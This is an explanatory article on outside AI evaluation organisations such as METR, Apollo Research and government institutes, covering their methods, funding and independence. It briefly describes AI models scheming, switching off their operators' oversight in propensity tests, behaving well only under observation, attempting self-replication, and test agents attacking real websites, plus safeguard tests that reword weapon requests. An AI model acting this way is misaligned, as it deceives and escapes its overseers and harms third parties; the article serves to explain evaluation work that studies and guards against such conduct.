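# AI evaluation organisations: what they test, for whom, and how they differ from red-teaming firms

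## The organisations that test AI from outside

AI evaluation organisations are outside bodies that test AI systems they neither built nor plan to buy. They include charities, companies and government bodies. They give a model questions and tasks and record what it does, try to get past its safeguards, or read the developer's internal records. They then report to the developer, a regulator or the public. Much of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It also covers the agents that companies build from these models, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Other testers look at narrower software, such as programs that rank job applicants.

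Developers, the companies that build the models, run their own tests. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, made the usual objection to relying on these tests alone, which is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to the summary in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, makes a gentler case for outside testers, saying that they can confirm a developer's claims, bring an independent method and supply expertise that the developer lacks.

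Few people outside the field paid much attention to independent AI testing before 2026. That year, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, and the heads of leading developers then promised to let independent auditors evaluate their models. In September, California's governor signed two laws on such evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). One sets standards for the organisations that would carry them out, and the other creates a registry of evaluators.

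### Evaluation, audit and red teaming

People in the field use words like "evaluation" and "verification" loosely, which has caused confusion about who has vouched for what. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) 
offers the most careful definitions. It proposes outside scrutiny of "frontier" developers, meaning those whose models are within about a year of the best. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification is the narrower task of confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training.

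An audit can include both, but it must also reach a conclusion that others can rely on. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure other people that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A team that measures how well a model writes malicious code has evaluated the model, but it has conducted an audit only if it also says whether the developer's claim about that ability is accurate or whether the model stays within the developer's stated limit.

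In red teaming, the tester plays the adversary and looks for a way to make the system do what its owner has forbidden. The most similar practice is penetration testing in computer security, where, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, testers search for unexpected failures and chain small weaknesses together instead of working down a checklist. A red-teamer can be content with a single attack that works, while an evaluator usually wants a repeatable measurement.

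Cutting across all this is the matter of what exactly is under test. There are three common objects.

- A capability evaluation finds out what a model can do when it tries, or when the tester makes it try, its best. For example, early tests at METR, an American nonprofit, examined whether a model could earn money, acquire more computing power and use it to make further copies of itself.
- A propensity evaluation finds out what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, Apollo Research, a London-born organisation that studies deception by AI, gives a model a goal that conflicts with its operators' wishes and watches whether it switches off their means of oversight.
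- A safeguard test finds out whether refusals, filters and similar protections hold under attack. For example, a tester might reword a request for help with a nerve agent in hundreds of ways to see whether any version gets an answer.

A good result on a model's capabilities, propensities or safeguards cannot stand in for the other two. If a model cannot help design a pathogen, its willingness to do so hardly matters for that danger. Once it can, safety depends on its propensities and its safeguards. Developers reason the same way. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes them adding refusals for the general public when a model proves very capable at hacking or biology.

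Testers also handle the model differently depending on whether they are testing its capabilities, safeguards or propensities. To measure capabilities, they try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called "elicitation". METR's staff told TIME in 2024 that they searched for the best prompts, gave the model useful tools and trained it further on relevant tasks, because a poor score without that help might only show that the testers had not tried hard. In a safeguard test, testers leave the protections on because those are what they are attacking. In a propensity evaluation, too much steering spoils the result, because misbehaviour the tester caused is little evidence of the model's own tendencies.

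### Four kinds of assessor

*Catastrophic-risk evaluators* test the most advanced models for abilities or behaviour that could lead to mass harm or to humans losing control of AI. METR and Apollo Research are the best known. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. These groups mostly work with developers around the time of a model's release, and developers often publish the findings in the model's system card, a document describing the model's tests and known risks.

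*Government institutes* do much of the same work with state authority. The two most important are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) describes CAISI as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The British institute also dropped "safety" from its name that year. The network that links such bodies in nine countries and the European Union has dropped the word too, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (UK AISI, 2026). In the American case, at least, the emphasis changed along with the name. NIST says CAISI's task is to measure and improve the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary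 standards, and presents its work in the network as a way to promote innovation and American values.

Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do all the testing, because most struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with the industry.

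*Present-harm auditors* check AI systems for damage that people already suffer, such as discrimination in hiring or danger to children. The Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the researcher Joy Buolamwini, campaigns and publishes research on biased systems. Humane Intelligence organises tests that involve people from outside the technology industry. ORCAA, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, audits algorithms for paying clients. These auditors usually examine a system in use and the people it affects, and often no language model is involved.

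Deb Raji, a researcher and auditor who spoke at the 2024 workshop, wants audits to widen further, to cover the whole social and technical arrangement around a system. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) reports that Raji also listed obstacles auditors face: no protection against retaliation, little standardisation, and little accountability for the audited party afterwards. Catastrophic-risk evaluators now make similar complaints, but they have the attention of governments and chief executives. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most.

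Clients hire *red-teaming firms* to attack their AI systems as a hostile user would, so that the clients can fix weaknesses before someone exploits them. Gray Swan and Haize Labs specialise in language models. Bugcrowd comes from ordinary software security, where it runs "bug bounty" programmes that pay independent researchers for each flaw they report. Its founder, Casey Ellis, told the 2024 workshop that finding vulnerabilities in AI is very similar to finding them in software. Chowdhury disagreed in part, saying that AI systems are probabilistic, so the same input can give different outputs, and that it is often hard to pin down what harm a system does or how. Both can be right, since a filter that someone can trick closely resembles a software flaw, while a slight but steady bias against one group of applicants does not.

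| Kind of assessor | Usual harm | Usual client | Main method | What it delivers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk evaluator | Mass harm or loss of human control | Developers of the most advanced models | Capability and propensity evaluations | A report to the developer, with a public version or a passage in the system card | Donors and foundations (METR); investors and philanthropy (Apollo Research) |
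| Government institute | Threats to national security and public safety | Its own government, with developers cooperating voluntarily | Capability evaluations and safeguard tests, often before release | Findings for the developer and the government; some public research | Taxpayers |
| Present-harm auditor | Discrimination, danger to children, wrong decisions about individuals | Companies that use AI, regulators, or the public | Comparison of outcomes between groups; tests of systems in use | An audit report or published study | The audited company, or foundations |
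| Red-teaming firm | Misuse or hijacking of one client's product | The company that builds or deploys the product | Attack | A confidential list of weaknesses, with working examples | The client |

### METR: from ARC Evals to a nonprofit of its own

Beth Barnes decided to leave OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after three years working on safety and forecasting. Barnes told TIME that a neutral third party should develop evaluations, and that an openly critical employee might argue for safety practices more effectively from outside. Barnes began the project alone that year. It was called ARC Evals because it was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. ARC Evals later described this arrangement as an incubation period. In December 2023 it became an independent nonprofit, METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

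METR first studied self-replication, out of concern that people could not simply turn off a model able to support and copy itself. Barnes told TIME that METR also chose the subject because it required less specialist knowledge than testing for biological weapons. METR soon widened its focus to autonomy more generally, meaning whether models could carry out complex tasks without oversight. In an early statement, it described its purpose as determining whether frontier models "pose a significant threat to humanity".

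METR examined OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, as well as Anthropic's Claude. Outsiders began to call METR an auditor and took its work as a form of clearance. In 2024 METR responded, "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It explained that the work had been an informal pilot under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal agreement that the results would affect the decision to release, and METR lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It also did not especially want to be an auditor, because its priority was the science of evaluation, meaning test procedures that a government, a developer's own team or another third party could use.

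Anyone who reads that an outside body "tested" a model can use the correction as a checklist. METR's staff had run real tests on both models, but an outsider could not rely on the result because the terms of the work allowed no public conclusion.

METR has since broadened its description of its work. It now says that it studies the most capable AI agents, and that its central question is whether the companies building them are heading towards a loss of control. Its stated mission is to discover and publish evidence about what these systems can do, what risks follow and how well countermeasures work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". The aim to publish is significant because the early agreements imposed silence. METR began by measuring capability, and this is still the core of its work, but its staff now also investigate incidents and research whether agents might take actions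 that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. Many developers' policies now include an earlier METR idea, that developers should scale up safeguards as measured capabilities rise.

According to a footnote on METR's page, earlier versions listed finding new cybersecurity exploits and fixes among the things AI would probably be able to do at some point. METR removed the item because AI systems can now do it.

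METR describes its work as evaluations, incident investigations and "other published assessments", and still does not call itself an auditor. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at METR, hold that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. But they count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. That seems fair, since the review tested a developer's written claims and reached a conclusion that outsiders could see.

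### Apollo Research: a specialist in deception

Apollo Research announced itself in 2023. Its chief executive and co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had completed a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning and worked on AI forecasting at the research group Epoch, according to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*. Apollo started from what models might hide, whereas METR had started from what they can do. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* attributes some of the most dangerous risks from AI to "scheming", which means that a model covertly pursues goals its developer or user did not intend. Scheming is hard to test for because a model that does it well would also behave well under observation.

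Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release in 2024, and such work has become routine. *A Science of Scheming*, published by Apollo, lists sixteen assessments between August 2024 and July 2026, including one in which Apollo declined to give any formal verdict. Twelve concern models from OpenAI, three Anthropic and one Meta. The list may be incomplete, since Apollo says it ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025, but it suggests that most of what Apollo knows about frontier models comes from testing OpenAI's.

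In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, an American type of for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' returns. It had been a nonprofit under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a project its legal status. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing faster than a nonprofit could serve. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer and raised money from investors. To protect its purpose, it reserved one of three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first to hold the seat.

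Apollo also has a separate product team. Its software, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write code and is meant to catch dangerous behaviour before it does damage. The company has opened an office in San Francisco but is still one of the field's small organisations.

### How big the field is, and how it has organised

Outside assessment of frontier AI is still a small field. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described it as growing and urged a rapid increase in the number of organisations able to do audits, without a loss of quality. Judging by staff counts at individual organisations, the field seems to be growing fast from a tiny base. METR had 20 employees in early 2024. By October 2026 it had grown but still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how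 models perform on the tasks of particular industries, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. If most of them are no larger than METR, they probably employ hundreds of people in total, or at most somewhat over a thousand, while the leading developers employ thousands each.

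Some AI evaluation organisations have shared a common body, the AI Evaluator Forum, since 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding how AI systems behave, founded and chairs the forum (Transluce, *Governance*). In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) counted twelve members in November 2026. Members include Transluce, METR, Guidelight AI Standards and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group concerned with technology and fundamental rights.

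Some organisations work more on the rules for outside testing than on the tests themselves. One is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank. In *The Launch of AVERI*, co-founder Miles Brundage says its purpose is to work out how to make third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal.

In December 2025 the Forum issued AEF-1, a standard and checklist that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the conditions cover access to the model, pay that depends on the findings, and when an evaluator should stand aside. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use it. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on how developers should treat "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work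 inside the company with access to its systems and staff. More than 200 people signed, including Buolamwini, Chowdhury, and staff of METR and SecureBio, all in a personal capacity, so people concerned with present harms and people concerned with catastrophe want much the same terms of access.

Bak-Coleman argues that many of the Forum's members share funders and former colleagues with the industry they propose to oversee, which would make them less independent than the letter asks evaluators to be.

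### Where the kinds overlap

The four kinds describe what organisations usually do, but many also do work of another kind. Irregular is a commercial security firm, yet it measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks, a capability evaluation that a nonprofit or government institute might run. Brundage and colleagues discuss it alongside METR and SecureBio. Scale AI, which sells training data to developers, became the first independent evaluator for the US government institute in 2025, to test subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Transluce has applied the Forum's standard to an evaluation concerning mental health, where people are already being harmed. Humane Intelligence runs public red-teaming exercises in which volunteers try to provoke biased or harmful answers.

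The distinction between evaluation and red teaming is also blurred in METR's own history. When OpenAI described the 2023 examination of GPT-4, it classed ARC's part as "expert red teaming", although ARC's staff were mainly measuring what the model could do. Some of METR's current research, on whether people could detect and contain an agent's unwanted actions, does come close to red teaming, since one way to find out is to attack the monitoring.

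Readers of an evaluation report therefore learn less from the evaluator's name than from the terms of the particular job. For example, under an arrangement that Anthropic announced in September 2026, staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will work inside Anthropic, test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. One commercial firm will thus carry out both a safeguard test and a propensity evaluation, and CNBC reports that Anthropic is paying for both.

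## Deciding which harm to test for: present harms and catastrophic risks

The terms of an assessment begin with the harm. Whoever commissions one has to settle what damage the assessor will look for, who would suffer it, and what observation would count as evidence of it. It is easy to skip this step, because nearly everyone agrees that AI needs auditing. They may then discover late, as Miranda Bogen put it in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, that "you only meant frontier models, I actually meant classifiers". (A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups, such as applicants to interview and applicants to reject.)

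How broadly to test for harms depends on how much is already known about them. Bogen, who started the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, places assessments on a spectrum from exploratory to specific. In the most exploratory, testers from varied backgrounds probe a system without a fixed list of problems, while the most specific check a single number or promise. Exploratory testing can find unexpected harms, but it cannot show that a system meets a standard. A New York City law that requires independent audits of automated hiring tools is at the specific end because it prescribes the bias metric. Bogen thinks it works well for comparing companies but badly for finding new forms of discrimination.

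### From a harm to a testable claim

An employer may suspect that its CV-ranking tool rejects women unfairly, and a developer may worry that its next model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Both have to turn that worry into a claim that a test could prove wrong. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) splits this into two stages, discovering the harm and then naming the standard the system should meet. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) describes much the same process for dangerous models. The evaluator writes a threat model, which sets out who could cause the harm and by which steps, and turns it into questions that a test can plausibly answer.

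| | Hiring tool | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who would suffer | Women who applied, most of them traceable | Anyone; there are no victims yet |
| How the harm would happen | The tool learned from past hiring that favoured men | A person without training uses the model to get past the steps that stop amateurs |
| Testable claim | Last year the tool selected women at no less than 80% of the rate for men | Novices with the model complete a harmless stand-in for one step no more often than novices with a search engine |
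| What the test leaves open | Whether a gap has a lawful explanation | Whether the other steps would still stop the attacker |

The employer can quickly calculate an impact ratio, which here is the women's selection rate divided by the men's. Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women applied, and the tool put forward 300 of the men and 100 of the women. The selection rates are 30% for men and 20% for women, so the ratio is 0.67. That fails the "four-fifths rule", a common American yardstick that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. A low ratio does not prove unfairness, because the two groups may have differed in relevant experience. A tool with a ratio of 0.9 could still be unfair if it marked down every applicant with a gap in employment after having a child.

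The developer has a harder job, since nobody can ethically run the full experiment. Evaluators therefore break the attack into steps and test the ones where lack of skill is the main obstacle, either by watching novices work in a laboratory or by questioning the model. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, building such a test can require expert question-writers, attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and classified data on existing engineered pathogens. They add that much of the work needs no security clearance, because testers can measure harmless skills, such as how well the model troubleshoots a failed experiment. The results are less direct evidence of harm than the employer's ratio, which is calculated from the rejections themselves, because troubleshooting is only one step towards an attack.

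### How the two kinds of work differ

Present-harm auditors mostly study systems already in use. Birhane and colleagues, who reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, count a study as an audit only if it examines a named target and could inform a judgement about it, which excludes papers that discuss fairness only in general terms. When a company keeps its product closed, auditors sometimes test a substitute. One team examined the exam-monitoring software Proctorio by testing OpenCV, the open-source software that Proctorio uses.

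Catastrophic-risk evaluators prefer to examine a model before its release, because a harm such as an epidemic can't be undone. They have no real outcomes to study, so they simulate the situation they fear, which always leaves some doubt about whether real attackers would do as well. Records of real outcomes have a different weakness. They become available only after the damage, since, as Bogen says, "you can't check if something's happening if it hasn't happened in the first place".

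A hiring auditor can take its standards from discrimination law, but a catastrophic-risk evaluator has mostly had to use thresholds that developers wrote into their own safety policies, though legislators have begun to set standards of their own. Brundage and colleagues compared company policies, the Californian and New York laws on frontier developers, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All of them fully cover information security risks such as model theft. The two state laws partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, and the European code covers both fully. Coverage is weakest for what Brundage and colleagues call emergent social phenomena, which include emotional dependence on chatbots and the encouragement of self-harm. The state laws omit these harms entirely, although people are already suffering from them.

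People affected by a hiring tool can take part in auditing it. Birhane and colleagues list reports from affected people as one way for auditors to learn what to look for, and describe an audit of child-welfare algorithms conducted through workshops with families and front-line workers. Nobody can report harm from a pandemic that has not happened, so virologists and security officials choose the scenario to test. That may be unavoidable, but it means a few people decide on everyone else's behalf.

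Evaluators also have to consider which kind of mistake would do more harm. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many people with harmless chest pain to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack, while a court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. A hiring audit is somewhat like a court case because it may end in an accusation against an employer. If the auditor misses a bias, people lose jobs, but next year's audit can still catch it. Testing for biological weapons is much closer to the emergency room, so evaluators should accept more false alarms, although these also do harm when a developer withholds a useful model.

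### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Writers used to call work on present harms "near-term" and work on catastrophic risks "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that these labels conflate four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. If timing alone decided the labels, they could easily be reversed. A hiring tool is ordinary technology, yet it could shut women out of a profession for a generation. A model that helps a novice with a pathogen might exist this year, and the harm would follow within months.

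The confusion has muddled real debates. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument never depended on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two actually disagreed about how important and how tractable the problem was.

The labels are also out of date, because many researchers now expect the danger within years. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", in a post that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. These are personal judgements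 and may be wrong, but they concern the next decade, not the long term.

The terms "present harm" and "catastrophic risk" also overlap, though they do describe what the organisations look for. The first refers to whether the damage has begun and the second to its size, so an AI-driven attack on a country's hospitals would be both.

### The dispute over priorities

In 2023 *Nature*'s editors asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that Price quotes to attack it. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues similarly in *Prospect* that if regulators plan around a "future fantasy", "we lose sight of where the real power lies". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks a decade of doomsday talk has mainly enriched the leading developers, since each time someone predicts extinction "VCs toss in billions more".

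This complaint makes several causal claims, and the evidence for them differs. One is that the public stops caring about present harms when it hears about existential risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about threats to humanity raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms stayed higher than concern about existential ones, and did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly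 missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no drop.

That is decent evidence about newspaper readers in 2024, but as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it cannot show how governments and foundations divide their attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains the investment more simply than Marcus does, attributing both the investment and the fear to the success of ChatGPT. That seems the likelier explanation for most of the boom, though talk of AI's immense power may still help a company raise funds.

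The UK's AI Safety Institute is the clearest case of an institution dropping present-harm work. When the government founded it in 2023, the prime minister said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told the chair of a parliamentary committee that it "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" because other programmes in the department dealt with those. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" and could not tell whether any plan to address these issues remained, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

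The case fits the complaint only in part. Kyle's letter also mentions danger from the models themselves, but it gives the institute more work on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms by any definition. Crime and national security displaced discrimination much more than speculation about extinction did, though the effect is the same for people whom an algorithm has wrongly turned down.

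People who work on catastrophic risk object that audits of past outcomes cannot catch a disaster that happens only once. Price argues that "the more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it needs to be" before anyone may ignore it. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above C/L. For example, a delayed release that costs a developer $100 million and would avert a pandemic costing $1 trillion is worthwhile if the chance of that pandemic is above one in 10,000.

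Critics reply that the probabilities are guesswork. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, compared the worry to fretting about "overpopulation on Mars". Marcus has never seen a careful account of how a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. Price concedes that with a large enough L the principle could forbid almost anything, but answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. But that answer relies on the estimates the critics distrust. Still, their doubts apply mostly to a machine that turns on humanity, and much less to the case of the novice, where the attacker is human and biologists understand the steps. Ng's comparison is also dated, now that AI agents have broken into real websites during tests.

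A harder problem for Price's principle is that it helps identify when a risk deserves attention, but not how much attention to divert from harms that are certain. Price accepts that time and money are limited and recommends handling both kinds of risk together. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) offers some support for this, arguing that the social and political damage from today's systems can make other existential risks worse. If so, some audits of present harm also help to prevent catastrophe.

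Others think the two sides have a common interest. Bogen, who does not come from the AI safety world, sees "so much shared interest" among the communities that work on AI policy. Birhane and colleagues report that auditors without a contract struggle to get information and risk retaliation from the companies they study. Brundage and colleagues, writing about frontier models, ask for "safe harbors", legal protection for testers who act in good faith.

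Both kinds of evaluator have an interest in legal access and protection, but they need different things from a law. A hiring auditor needs an employer's records of who applied and who got through, broken down by sex, while an evaluator of biological risks needs the model itself, preferably a version that doesn't refuse requests. A law that guaranteed one kind of access might do nothing for the other, and a safe harbour that covered only frontier models would leave the hiring auditor without legal protection.

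### What goes untested

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined what testers publish on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. The team collected 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them wholly from third parties. Annotators scored each source on each subject from 0 to 3, where 0 meant nothing reported, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little method, and 3 enough detail to understand the test. The team also interviewed ten people who worked for developers.

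Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Some of that gap probably comes from the method. The team found third-party papers by searching for each subject, so papers that didn't test it would rarely turn up, whereas a developer that reported nothing on a subject scored zero. But the developers' scores are low even without the comparison. In a sample of providers, Google had the highest average at 1.30, while OpenAI averaged 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and the French company Mistral 0.32.

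Environmental reporting fell from an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Reuel and colleagues also describe a decline in bias reporting, though their quarterly figures for it fluctuate more, with a low of 0.23 in 2024 and a recovery to 1.09 in the last quarter they studied. One interviewee at a company said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay", and added that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required.

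The labour behind the data received the least coverage. Only 8.06% of developers' reports mentioned it, and third parties published almost nothing about it, because outsiders cannot find out how many people labelled the data, or in which countries, unless the developer discloses it. Sensitive content got the most attention, which interviewees attributed to companies' fear of embarrassment. This suggests that companies do test for a present harm when it threatens their reputation.

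The study scored how much detail a report gave, not whether the test was sound. It covered general-purpose models, so it would exclude a CV-ranking tool. Reuel and colleagues also left out evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI because subjects such as biosecurity were beyond the study's scope. Their numbers therefore cannot show whether testing for catastrophe drew effort away from social impacts. The developers they interviewed mostly blamed politics, reputation and a lack of good methods.

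### Who gets to choose the harm

People who take part in an evaluation may have little say over what it tests for. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for distinguishing taking part from having control. Its four parts are power, access, adequacy and independence. Power means control over the design of the test (which harms, tasks and scoring) and over the resources it runs on (computing power, data, funding and the models). Access concerns the terms on which an evaluator can use those resources, and adequacy concerns whether the test is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform. An evaluator is independent if it can choose a target, run the test, publish and carry on without anyone's approval. Adan and colleagues also ask whether an evaluator could ever reach a position to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 conditions.

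Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025, with three researchers coding each one from public documents. Only two reached high independence: a Ugandan group's study of speech recognition and a South African study of how well models detect sentiment in African languages. In both, the African teams controlled the design and the resources. Teams that controlled only the design reached partial independence at most. Adan and colleagues admit that this result follows partly from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

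Kenya's AI safety institute joined two international testing exercises in 2025. In the first, its staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the second, they added local dangers to the test by writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But the harm categories and the scoring came from elsewhere, and there is no published evidence that Kenya ran a model itself. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyan staff were well placed to notice its errors, but they had little control over it.

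Canada, a rich country, also has no recorded model runs in any of the network's three published exercises, so money does not fully explain the pattern. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a bigger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise should lead the testing for at least one category of harm, including the scoring, and get direct access to the models.

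## Choosing an assessor: money, skill and independence

A buyer who has decided which harm to test for needs an assessor. The most skilled people often used to work for the developer, may want a job there later, or need its goodwill to do their work. Insisting on an assessor with no ties to the developer would probably result in a poor test, so the buyer has to decide which ties are acceptable for each question.

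### Matching the task to the assessor

Thurnherr and colleagues compare four possible builders of tests of dangerous models: a government, a government working with contractors, a grant-funded third party, and the AI company itself. They use nine criteria to find who is both capable of building a given test and suitable to build it. Buyers can use the same distinction, because an organisation with the necessary skill may still be unsuitable.

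A government institute is best placed to answer questions that depend on classified information. For example, it can compare a model's advice with classified files on real weapons programmes, which a tester without security clearance cannot do. But the institute also serves a government, whose priorities can change abruptly, as they did for the British institute in 2025.

Nonprofit evaluators suit questions that no client is eager to pay for, such as whether developers are losing control of their own agents. That work depends more on good engineers and access to the models than on classified information. An employer who wants a CV-ranking tool checked would get little help from those engineers. It needs an auditor who knows discrimination law and statistics and can work from records of who was rejected.

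A commercial security firm is a sensible choice for a company that wants to find weaknesses in its own product. Having the client pay for the assessment does little harm in this case, because the client suffers if the firm misses something. Who pays matters far more when people outside the company are meant to rely on the result.

Some tests are too large for almost any outside assessor to run. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could retrain them to give serious help with biological or cyber attacks. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure for such an experiment. OpenAI therefore asked outside assessors to review its method instead, and changed the final procedure in response to their comments.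 The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of review "confirmation". It costs less than a new test by outsiders, but the reviewers start from the developer's idea of what to test.

OpenAI also gave a panel of specialists a version of its model that refuses nothing, let them try their own biological scenarios, and had them score how much the model would help an expert and a novice. Asking specialists is quick and draws on real experience, though they may have forgotten what beginners find hard.

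### What each way of paying encourages

METR relies mainly on donations. According to CNBC, it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable because donors may pay commitments over several years. Its listed supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AISI. Donations let an evaluator choose its own questions and publish findings that no client would have paid for. But donors can lose interest, and Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, judged philanthropy too unpredictable to support a whole field.

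METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses their models for free. This is valuable because developers usually charge by the "token", a fragment of text, and long tests of agents use a great many. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". This dependence is harder to remove than a fee because, although a donor could cover the computing bill, only the developer can give access to an unreleased model.

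OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Apollo Research takes the opposite view and generally asks for a fair market fee, arguing that evaluators deserve proper pay, as in any established industry. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out both pay that depends on the outcome and any other grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation.

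Apollo's rules deal with the crude forms of influence, but they cannot stop Apollo wanting to be hired again. Most of its listed assessments concern OpenAI's models, and if most of its income also comes from OpenAI, losing that client would badly damage its finances. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC the fear that follows an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

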